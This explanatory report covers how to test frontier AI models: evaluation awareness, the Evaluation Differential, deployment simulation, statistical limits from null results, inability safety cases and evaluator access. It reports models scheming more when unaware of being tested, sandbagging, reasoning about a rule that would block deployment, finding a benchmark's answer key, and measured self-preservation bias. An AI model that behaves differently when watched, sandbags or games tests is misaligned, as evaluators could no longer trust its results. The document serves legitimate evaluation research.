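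This result is limited because the experiment didn't test Anthropic's method and the trained model mostly recognised exams. With its standard prompt, the model produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the methods would detect a model's suspicion that a harmful request is a trap.

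### Does awareness change behaviour?

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. In the 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by editing the model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test and decreased when they added such thoughts. Training the model against scheming had also reduced covert misbehaviour, but it made the model more aware of its situation, so part of the reduction may have come from the model recognising tests.

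Other researchers alter a model's activations directly, a method called steering. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering one open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards awareness of being tested lowered its measured self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away from awareness left the score almost unchanged, possibly because there was little awareness to reduce. Words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's ordinary answers.

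Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer, so testers have to measure its effect for each model and each behaviour. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that stated awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). During o3's ability training, metagaming rose but misbehaviour showed no significant overall change. A model can also misjudge what the tester wants. In one *SayDo* episode, a model suspected that the right answer in a simulated test was to refuse, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

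### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a measure of this effect. Let *P*(test) be the average score for some behaviour when the tasks come in test-like contexts, and *P*(use) the average score when the same tasks come in contexts like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is:

*ED* = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

For a harmful behaviour, a negative value means the model looks safer in tests than it is in use. Applying the definition requires knowing how the model behaves in the two contexts, but not what it believes.

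An average over both contexts can't reveal the differential. To prove this, Vishwarupe and colleagues compare two imaginary models, with half of the runs in each context:

| | Rate in test-like contexts | Rate in use-like contexts | Average | *ED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The average depends on the sum of the two rates, while the differential is the gap between them. The same sum is compatible with many gaps, so more runs would make the average more precise but wouldn't reveal the gap. An ordinary safety test is even less informative, because it may contain no use-like contexts.

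In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 percentage points. Then:

*P*(use) = *P*(test) − *ED* = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

The model passes the test comfortably, but in use it schemes at two and a half times the rate the developer's limit allows. The 20-point gap is an assumption, but a gap of just over five points would be enough to put the model over the limit.

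Even with such a gap, the test shows that the model can scheme, because it did so in 5% of runs. The gap makes any claim about how often the model schemes in use much weaker, though knowing the gap's direction would still show whether 5% is too high or too low. A claim that the rate is below a limit may be false, as in the example.

The measure's main weakness is that someone must first build a convincing use-like context. The two versions of a task must be equally difficult, or the gap between results will partly reflect difficulty. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to sort the two kinds of context without labels, but a model may notice cues that people miss. Testers could ask the model instead, but that would rely on the imperfect measures of awareness that the differential was meant to avoid. Some tasks, such as custom red-teaming scenarios, exist only as tests. If nobody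 can build a defensible comparison, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the claim about real use as undetermined.

The 2025 experiments show that thoughts about testing affected behaviour, but they don't solve this problem, because a test with those thoughts removed still differs from real use in many other ways. They suggest the direction of the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, but don't establish its size.

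### Why is propensity harder to measure than ability?

A propensity test is meant to measure what a model does when it has no special reason to behave well. A model that believes it is being watched has such a reason, so its awareness can undermine the result even if it is completely open about being aware. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

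Ability tests are usually less affected when a model knows it is being tested. A model that recognises a hacking exercise still needs the skill to complete it, and testers often tell the model to do its best anyway. If it succeeds, it has at least that much ability. The main exception is when recognising the test lets the model take a shortcut, as when Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp and found the answer key.

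Test awareness most undermines an ability test when a developer wants to use a low score as evidence of safety. If a model has a reason to do badly, it may sandbag (deliberately underperform), so awareness threatens claims about both propensity and ability. OpenAI gave o3 a set of questions and told it that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. Over the course of ability training, the model reasoned more and more about being in a test. There was no such increase when OpenAI reversed the rule so that low scores would block deployment. Under the original rule, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% of runs at the end of that training to 10.8% at release.

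### Can testers hide or suppress the signs of a test?

Making tasks more realistic is an obvious remedy, and removing cues lowered Anthropic's internal readings. Keeping the questions secret isn't enough. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% of transcripts from one private OpenAI question set as tests, and 99.5% from a private coding test, although it was unlikely to have seen either. Testers can remove an odd file name, but a scenario that gives a model a perfect opportunity to do serious harm may look suspicious however well they write it.

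Training the model not to mention tests would be worse than doing nothing, because the model could still recognize tests but no longer show visible signs of it. Donnelly and colleagues produced this effect on purpose.

Testers with access to the model's weights can try steering it to behave as if it were in ordinary use. Hua and colleagues had some success with this on a model they had trained to act differently in tests. But steering may fail where the cues that it is being tested are strongest. In Donnelly's model, steering away from test awareness reduced how often the section sign appeared on MMLU only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Adding a statement to the prompt that the interaction wasn't an evaluation reduced it to 0.1%. But a model trained on one simple rule may respond unusually well to such a statement, and a real model might treat it as a sign of a test.

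Steering can also affect more than awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering modestly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general tasks. Random changes of the same size didn't reproduce steering's effects on behaviour, which suggests the direction of the change mattered. The loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a propensity test, but in an ability test it could hide some of the skill the tester is looking for.

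### Tests built from real usage

Developers can avoid inventing contexts by reusing real ones. OpenAI introduced "production evaluations" of this kind in 2025 and developed them into what it now calls deployment simulation. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
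2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds, and use their rates to forecast what will happen after release.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and check the forecast.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. This is the best evidence so far that a test can pass for ordinary use. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model tested before release would have to continue an older model's. In *EvalDetectBench*, some models' writing looked more like a test than others', and this difference persisted even after the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages. A new model might therefore notice that a different model wrote the earlier messages.

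The forecasts were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000 messages, the actual rate might be 15. For types of prohibited content whose rates changed substantially between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

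Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had little information, its imitations fooled a judge model only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, its imitations fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, about what we would expect if the judge were guessing.

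More seriously, the method can miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also contain few requests that only a more capable model could fulfil. The method is therefore much better for measuring common propensities than the most dangerous abilities, and OpenAI describes it as a complement to adversarial testing.

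A further problem for outside testers is that they can't see a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Public data can support a rough independent check of a chat model, but nobody has shown that this works for agents.

These tests fall between passive evidence and active tests. The conversations are usage records, and the tester doesn't choose what the users ask, so a simple simulation is much like running an old question set on a new model. The test becomes more active as the tester controls more of the conditions, for example by rebuilding the tools or selecting conversations likely to cause trouble. Rewriting the users' messages to ask for help with an attack would make it a fully active test of a dangerous ability,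 but each change would also make the conversation less like the real ones that GPT-5.2 couldn't distinguish from simulations.

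## What does it prove when a test finds nothing?

A deployment simulation can miss a rare harm that doesn't appear in its sample. Similarly, when any test ends without a success, the model may lack the ability or the tester may have stopped too soon.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of independent runs. The chance that it fails all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find a 95% upper limit on *p*, we look for the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

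*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten failures, the upper limit on the model's success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds in 1% of tries has a 90% chance of failing all ten runs, but an attacker who makes 300 tries with it has a 95% chance of at least one success.

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) turns the formula around to give the number of failures a tester needs. To support the claim that the success rate is below *ε*, with a 5% risk of error, the number is:

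*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *ε*)

For a success rate of 1%, that is 299 runs. Doctors have the same problem with side effects that no patient has had yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with an influential 1983 warning that zero observed events don't mean zero risk.

If the attacker can make *k* tries, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*):

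| Failed runs in the test | Limit for one try | Limit for 10 tries | Limit for 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

When every test run fails, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of tries is always 95%. To lower that limit to 5%, the tester needs about 58 failed runs for every try the attacker might make. These are limits, not estimates, so the true chance may well be zero. Few testers can afford to lower the limit much. Getting it below 1% for a single try on each of AISI's 71 practice hacking tasks would take about 21,000 runs, which would cost about $212,000 at the $10 average that AISI reported for its long runs.

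### When is a clean result strong evidence?

The number of runs matters less if each run is very likely to bring out the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, that the model is dangerous and that its risk is acceptable. If *q₁* is the chance that one run produces the harmful result from a dangerous model, and *q₀* is the chance for an acceptable one, then *n* clean runs multiply the odds of danger by:

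((1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*))^*n*

With a fixed set of 520 prompts, a *q₁* of 0.1% and a *q₀* of 0.05%, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.77, a reduction of less than a quarter. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign cuts those odds to a ninth. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much.

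These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows *q₁* for most real procedures. Testers could estimate it by running the procedure on model organisms known to have the ability. In a capability test, *q₀* is usually close to zero, because a model without the ability seldom succeeds by luck. The strength of a clean result then depends almost entirely on *q₁*, and the main way to raise *q₁* is better elicitation.

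A benchmark that finds no harm can still be good evidence about common harms. For a model whose harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, Kaur finds that 458 prompts without a harmful response shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. For very rare harms, no practical benchmark is big enough. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response can't halve the odds of the higher rate.

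### Which tasks and set-ups does the limit cover?

A limit calculated this way applies only to the tasks and set-up the tester used. If a faulty tool makes an agent fail 300 times, the limit is still 1% for that agent, but it doesn't apply to the same model with a working tool. The limit is also hard to extend to other tasks. A tester who picks 50 puzzles at random from a collection can draw conclusions about the rest of the collection, but as Barnett and Thiergart point out, real tasks don't come from a standardised set.

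Correlated results raise the limit further. Suppose a model fails ten puzzles ten times each. If the 100 runs were independent, the limit would be 3%. If the model either always or never solves a given puzzle, the repeats add no information, so the sample is effectively ten puzzles and the limit is 26%. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same puzzle, the earlier formula for runs in groups gives a limit of roughly 10%.

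Hierarchical models handle such data better. They estimate how much results vary between puzzles and between repeated runs of the same puzzle, and they use results from each puzzle to improve the estimates for the others. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses one in optstop, a free AISI tool that ends a test early once the estimate is precise enough. By default, this is when the 97% interval for the success rate is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trial settings with about 2,000 planned runs each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs with very little change in the scores.

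Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test." When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. Under the simple formula for zero successes, this raises the number of failures needed from about 69 to about 349, though the tool's own model would give different numbers. None of the nine settings tested this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

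Tests on known tasks, however many times they are run, don't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. Testers can instead read transcripts of ordinary use and estimate the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. A classic estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions, so 12 such kinds in 3,000 sessions gives 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. It reports 1,000 simulated tests on 4,961 recorded sessions, for which the researchers could calculate the true chance. Such a limit applies only to sessions like the ones in the sample, and an attacker's sessions may be very different.

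### What do failures at separate steps prove?

Testers often divide a long task into steps and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what testers can conclude if every run fails. In its example, an agent fails all ten runs at each of four steps, and the tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

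If the success rate is the same at every step, the highest rate compatible with 40 failures is:

1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.8%

The chance of passing four such steps in a row is only about 0.006%. If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a mistake, the chance stays that low for only 10 attempts. A tester therefore needs to know whether an attacker would lose the access gained so far when a hacking attempt fails.

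Both figures depend on the assumption that success rates during a real attack never exceed those measured from the prepared positions, whatever happened earlier in the attack. The test provides no way to check this. If success at both steps of a two-step task depended only on the same discovery, and an agent made that discovery in 10% of attacks, it would complete both steps in 10% of attacks, not the 1% expected if the steps were independent.

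### The inability argument

A developer who wants to rely on a clean result has to connect it to a claim about harm. Other industries, such as nuclear energy and aviation, do this with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, adapted the idea to AI in work by the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI. Their template is for an inability argument, which claims that a model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. In simplified form, it runs like this:

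1. The harm requires the model to have ability X.
2. The test tasks are no harder than X, so a model with X would pass them.
3. The testers drew out as much ability as an attacker could.
4. The model did not underperform on purpose.
5. The model failed the tasks, so it can't cause the harm.

In the main example, the harm is an attack on critical infrastructure by someone with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise. Ability X is enough skill to raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The tasks are practice puzzles in finding and exploiting flaws, and evaluators set the pass mark based on how non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The developer begins with the easiest routes to harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

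Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. A company under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly on, and governments may keep some methods of attack secret. The argument also can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on the developer to watch for new attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary, but a developer can't take a model offline once its weights are public.

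For misuse, the weakest premise is that testers drew out as much ability as an attacker could. This has often been false, as when a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%. It can also become false after the test, if someone discovers a better method. Testers can make up for doubts about the tasks by choosing easier ones, but they can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024 and thought it very unlikely in the models of the time. Developers can no longer dismiss it so easily, since newer models have sandbagged in artificial experiments.

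The template also treats every claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in later work. If the four premises are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 66%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, a developer would have to be almost 99% sure of each premise.

AISI describes the template as a proof of concept. A full safety case would also cover matters such as the organisation's safety culture and staff training. In August 2024, AISI thought arguments based on capability tests were enough for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. OpenAI can't make such an argument about hacking for GPT-6 Astra, which it has rated Critical. A developer could still use one for a weaker model or a narrower claim.

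### Can a test ever rule an ability out?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations set only lower bounds on ability, partly because models can learn from what they read while working. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from information it finds during the full task, so even failure on all the components is weak evidence that it would fail at the whole task.

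They are most pessimistic about a model acting on its own, because testers would have to find nearly everything it can do, including by methods no person would think of. Further training may not help, since people can't demonstrate a skill that no person has.

Testers don't need certainty if they leave enough margin. Someone who can't lift 20 kg after months of training is very unlikely to lift 200 kg next week. Similarly, a model that fails tasks much easier than a real attack, despite good elicitation, probably can't carry out the attack. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds so that a model that scores below them wouldn't immediately become dangerous with a better scaffold or better training data.

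This reply works only if success at the easy task is necessary for the harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that an unexpected route to the same harm would make the easy task irrelevant. A model's abilities can also be very uneven, so it may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. The analogy with lifting is reasonable for a model that fails many different easy tasks, but poor for one that fails only one kind.

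The margin also has to allow for progress between tests. If the length of task that a developer's models can complete doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A developer that relies on early warning signs would need them to appear at less than about a third of the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart add that a warning sign and the dangerous ability could appear at the same time, in which case no testing schedule would leave enough time to react.

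I.e. the dispute is partly about how much certainty to demand.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing a test can't prove a model incapable, but failing by a wide margin can make the ability unlikely enough to justify a decision about misuse. This reasoning is less useful for the strongest models, because they pass the easy tasks and the developer then has no basis for ruling out the ability.

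### How do developers decide when they are unsure?

A test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, give good reason to think it hasn't, or leave the matter open. The third outcome is common, so the developer needs a rule for it. If safeguards cost *C* and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost *L*, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever:

*P*(dangerous) > *C* / *L*

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of the safeguards, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify them. A developer can therefore act as if a model has reached a threshold even when it thinks the model probably hasn't. In practice, it can't estimate these numbers with any precision. Goemans and colleagues use qualitative thresholds because they think numerical ones would look more rigorous than anyone can currently make them.

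OpenAI has followed this reasoning by treating models as High, as a precaution, without proof that they had reached that level. When it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it put the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, which makes sense when a mistake could be disastrous. But security staff and biologists may lose access to useful abilities because of a danger that doesn't exist.

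As a precaution, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its level for help with known chemical or biological weapons. It relied on a null result to conclude that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A mistake about CB-1 would mean unnecessary safeguards, but a mistake about CB-2 could leave a more dangerous model with too few.

A null result can rest on little evidence. In the expert sessions behind Anthropic's earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, nobody gave the model the top score for uplift. The reviewer guessed that fewer than ten experts took part. If there were nine, and we treat them as a random sample of qualified experts, up to 28% of all such experts might have given the top score. Anthropic also had evidence from outside the sessions.

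Company policies leave a lot of room for judgement in these cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that have no measurable meaning. The scores reflect only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests. But an outsider can't predict from its written policy what the company will do after an unclear result.

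### What do outsiders need to check a null result?

An outside evaluator who wants to check an inability argument needs enough access to test its premises. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
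|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes from a helpful-only version | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal activity and train the model on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as test methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to internal activity, and freedom to choose the training objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and red-teaming transcripts | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

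With AL1, an evaluator can try new tasks and prompts and can sometimes get around refusals. Checking whether a model is hiding an ability is much harder without training it further, which has been the most effective way to recover hidden abilities. An outsider who wants to confirm that a strong model can't do something therefore needs at least AL2.

More access also creates risks. Evaluators who can train a model may learn how to get past its safeguards, and detailed readings of its internal activity can reveal how the developer built it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, bringing evaluators on site, or giving them accounts that expire.

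Evaluators need time as well. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues think three weeks or less usually isn't long enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Time matters more for a null result than for a positive one, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability on the second day already has an answer. But a longer period can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during testing.

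Readers without access to the model depend on what the developer reports. To interpret a null result, they need to know at least how many tasks and runs the test included, which tools and budgets the agent had, and whether anyone read the failed runs. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives developers a common list of what to disclose. In February 2026, AISI published a post on consensus and open questions from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which continued its work on best practice in Seoul later that year.

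### Legal duties

The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice. The Code requires them to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office and give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't explain in detail what appropriate access means. Charnock and colleagues believe their three access levels match the Code's three standards (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes), though this is their own interpretation.

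California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This could reward vague promises, because it is hard to prove that a company violated a framework that says only that it "may consider" a pause.

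Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to go further by requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them to independent experts, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing and justifying the assumptions would help readers even if regulators never required development to stop. Requiring a stop would be much more disruptive, since Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified for any frontier model.

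### The dispute over AISI's access

The UK has no major AI developer of its own, and AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. That access was interrupted on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release testing. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

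Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

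A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements could be true if US testers had seen Astra first. The British government played down the effect of the request and said it was working closely with the US.

On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presents this as a reversal by the US. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access and that the announcement didn't name every model under test, so we can't tell from the announcement whether AISI received the models it had missed. Narayan was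 confident that access would continue, but he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."
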